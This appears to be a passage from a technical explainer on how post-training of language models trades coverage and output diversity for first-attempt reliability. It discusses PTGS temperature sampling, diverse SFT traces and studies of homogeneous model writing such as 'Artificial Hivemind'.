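Most users want one answer they can rely on. Someone who asks an agent to buy a shirt wants it to order the right size the first time. For these users, Gemma's post-training was a clear improvement, since it more than doubled the success rate on the first attempt and made the agent succeed on all 128 attempts at a quarter of the tasks.

Coverage is valuable when failed attempts do little harm and there is a reliable way to recognise a success. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard a thousand bad proofs and keep a good one, and a programmer with thorough tests can do much the same. Without such a check, a correct answer among 31 wrong ones is not much use. Even with a check, a task that the model solves 2% of the time takes 50 attempts on average, and each attempt costs money.

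Developers also need coverage because training can't reinforce a solution the model never produces, as in the forgetting that Shen and colleagues studied. A model with a high pass@1 may therefore be a good product but a poor starting point for more training.

A customer with a large budget could keep both the base and post-trained models. Oh and colleagues tested a rule that estimates the tax on each task from 32 trial attempts, then uses the estimate to choose which model to use. On WebShop, this raised the largest models' average pass@128 by 13.6 points over using the post-trained versions alone. However, the rule needs a way to check the trial attempts, and those made with the rejected model use extra compute.

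### Changing how the model explores

The simplest way to get more varied attempts is to raise the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. If two options have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, those probabilities become about 72% and 28% at 1.5, and 89% and 11% at 0.67. Raising the temperature of the post-trained models usually improved their coverage at larger numbers of attempts, but it never improved pass@1 and sometimes lowered it. It had little effect on Gemma 4 31B.

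Oh and colleagues instead varied the temperature during reinforcement learning, with a method called posterior-tempered group sampling (PTGS). It works as follows:

1. For each training task, the code keeps a running count of successes and failures, with less weight on older attempts.
2. It uses these counts to draw an estimate, p, of the model's current success rate. The draw is random, and it varies more when there is little evidence.
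3. It sets a higher temperature for tasks with a low p and a lower one for tasks with a high p.
4. The model makes a new group of attempts at that temperature, and training continues as usual.

In the experiments with PPO, the rule at the end of training was:

temperature = 1.5^(1 − 2p)

A task the model never solves gets a temperature of 1.5, one it solves half the time gets 1, and one it always solves gets 0.67. The higher temperatures are meant to produce occasional successes on hard tasks. If a higher temperature raised the success rate on a task from 1% to 3%, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts would rise from 15% to 39%. A higher temperature won't always help, but for most of training, groups with no successes were rarer with PTGS than without it.

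To test PTGS, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban, where the player pushes a box onto a target, and FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole. They used PPO and GRPO, which scores each attempt against others at the same task. For GRPO, they replaced the 1.5 in the temperature rule with 1.4 on Sokoban and 1.2 on FrozenLake. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@128, in per cent.

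| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.7 / 76.6 | 26.3 / 89.1 |
| PPO | 46.5 / 55.0 | 63.7 / 74.1 |
| PPO with PTGS | 61.1 / 69.7 | 65.0 / 80.0 |
| GRPO | 36.5 / 55.3 | 63.4 / 77.8 |
| GRPO with PTGS | 39.1 / 72.5 | 67.3 / 81.2 |

The objection about undisclosed recipes is weaker for the rows without PTGS, where the training is known. In those rows, reinforcement learning alone reduced coverage by 11 to 22 points. The starting model had already been through general post-training, so these losses add to any that training caused.

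PTGS improved both scores in all four comparisons but never fully restored the starting model's coverage. The figures average five runs, tested on only 64 tasks per game. With PPO, the gain in coverage is about 2.7 times its standard error on Sokoban but only 1.5 times on FrozenLake, so the FrozenLake gain could be chance. The team chose PPO's temperature range after comparing four, which slightly favours PTGS. Training PPO at a fixed higher or lower temperature did not match PTGS on coverage in either game. Nobody yet knows whether PTGS would prevent a loss as large as Gemma's on WebShop.

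A developer can also protect coverage before reinforcement learning starts. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares two copies of OLMo3-7B, one fine-tuned on a varied selection of worked solutions and the other on a selection of similar ones. Both then had the same reinforcement learning. On kinds of problem absent from the fine-tuning data, pass@8 was 16.9 points higher for the copy trained on varied solutions. It solved 1,133 questions that the other copy missed, and missed only 53 that the other solved.

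### Sameness in open-ended writing

Loss of variety also matters in writing, where there is no correct answer. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the stages of post-training and found that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than supervised fine-tuned models, but produced less varied outputs.

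A reward model could cause this by scoring one of several equally good answers above the others. Suppose readers like two metaphors equally and the starting model is equally likely to write either, but the reward model scores one 0.05 higher. With a KL penalty at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the best policy would write the higher-scoring metaphor 12 times as often as the other.

Some evidence suggests that reward models do have such preferences. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. The reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well among answers of similar quality than across all answers.

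The main part of that study measured how similar models' answers are. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times. Another model converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the team compared these lists on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between pairs of different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

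These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good answers to the same request normally are. Jiang and colleagues gave a reference range of 0.1 to 0.2, but that was for answers to unrelated requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests implied.

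Counting ideas measures repetition more clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. The figure was 90.2% for answers from 43 of the original study's models. Users complained about GPT-5.2's prose, but a reader might find nothing wrong with any one of these metaphors, because the repetition becomes obvious only across many answers.

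People might overuse the river too, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online workers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Simply rewording the request recovers some of the missing variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Across 12 topics, the strongest rewordings reduced the share of answers with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers that were hard to classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The rewordings therefore spread the answers more evenly, but it isn't clear that the models could produce many more ideas.

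Neither study compares base models with their post-trained versions, so they can't show that post-training caused the river metaphors. A developer could test this by asking each version for a metaphor 50 times, discarding the bad ones and comparing how often the most common idea appears. If the bad ones were kept, off-topic answers from the base model would count as variety.
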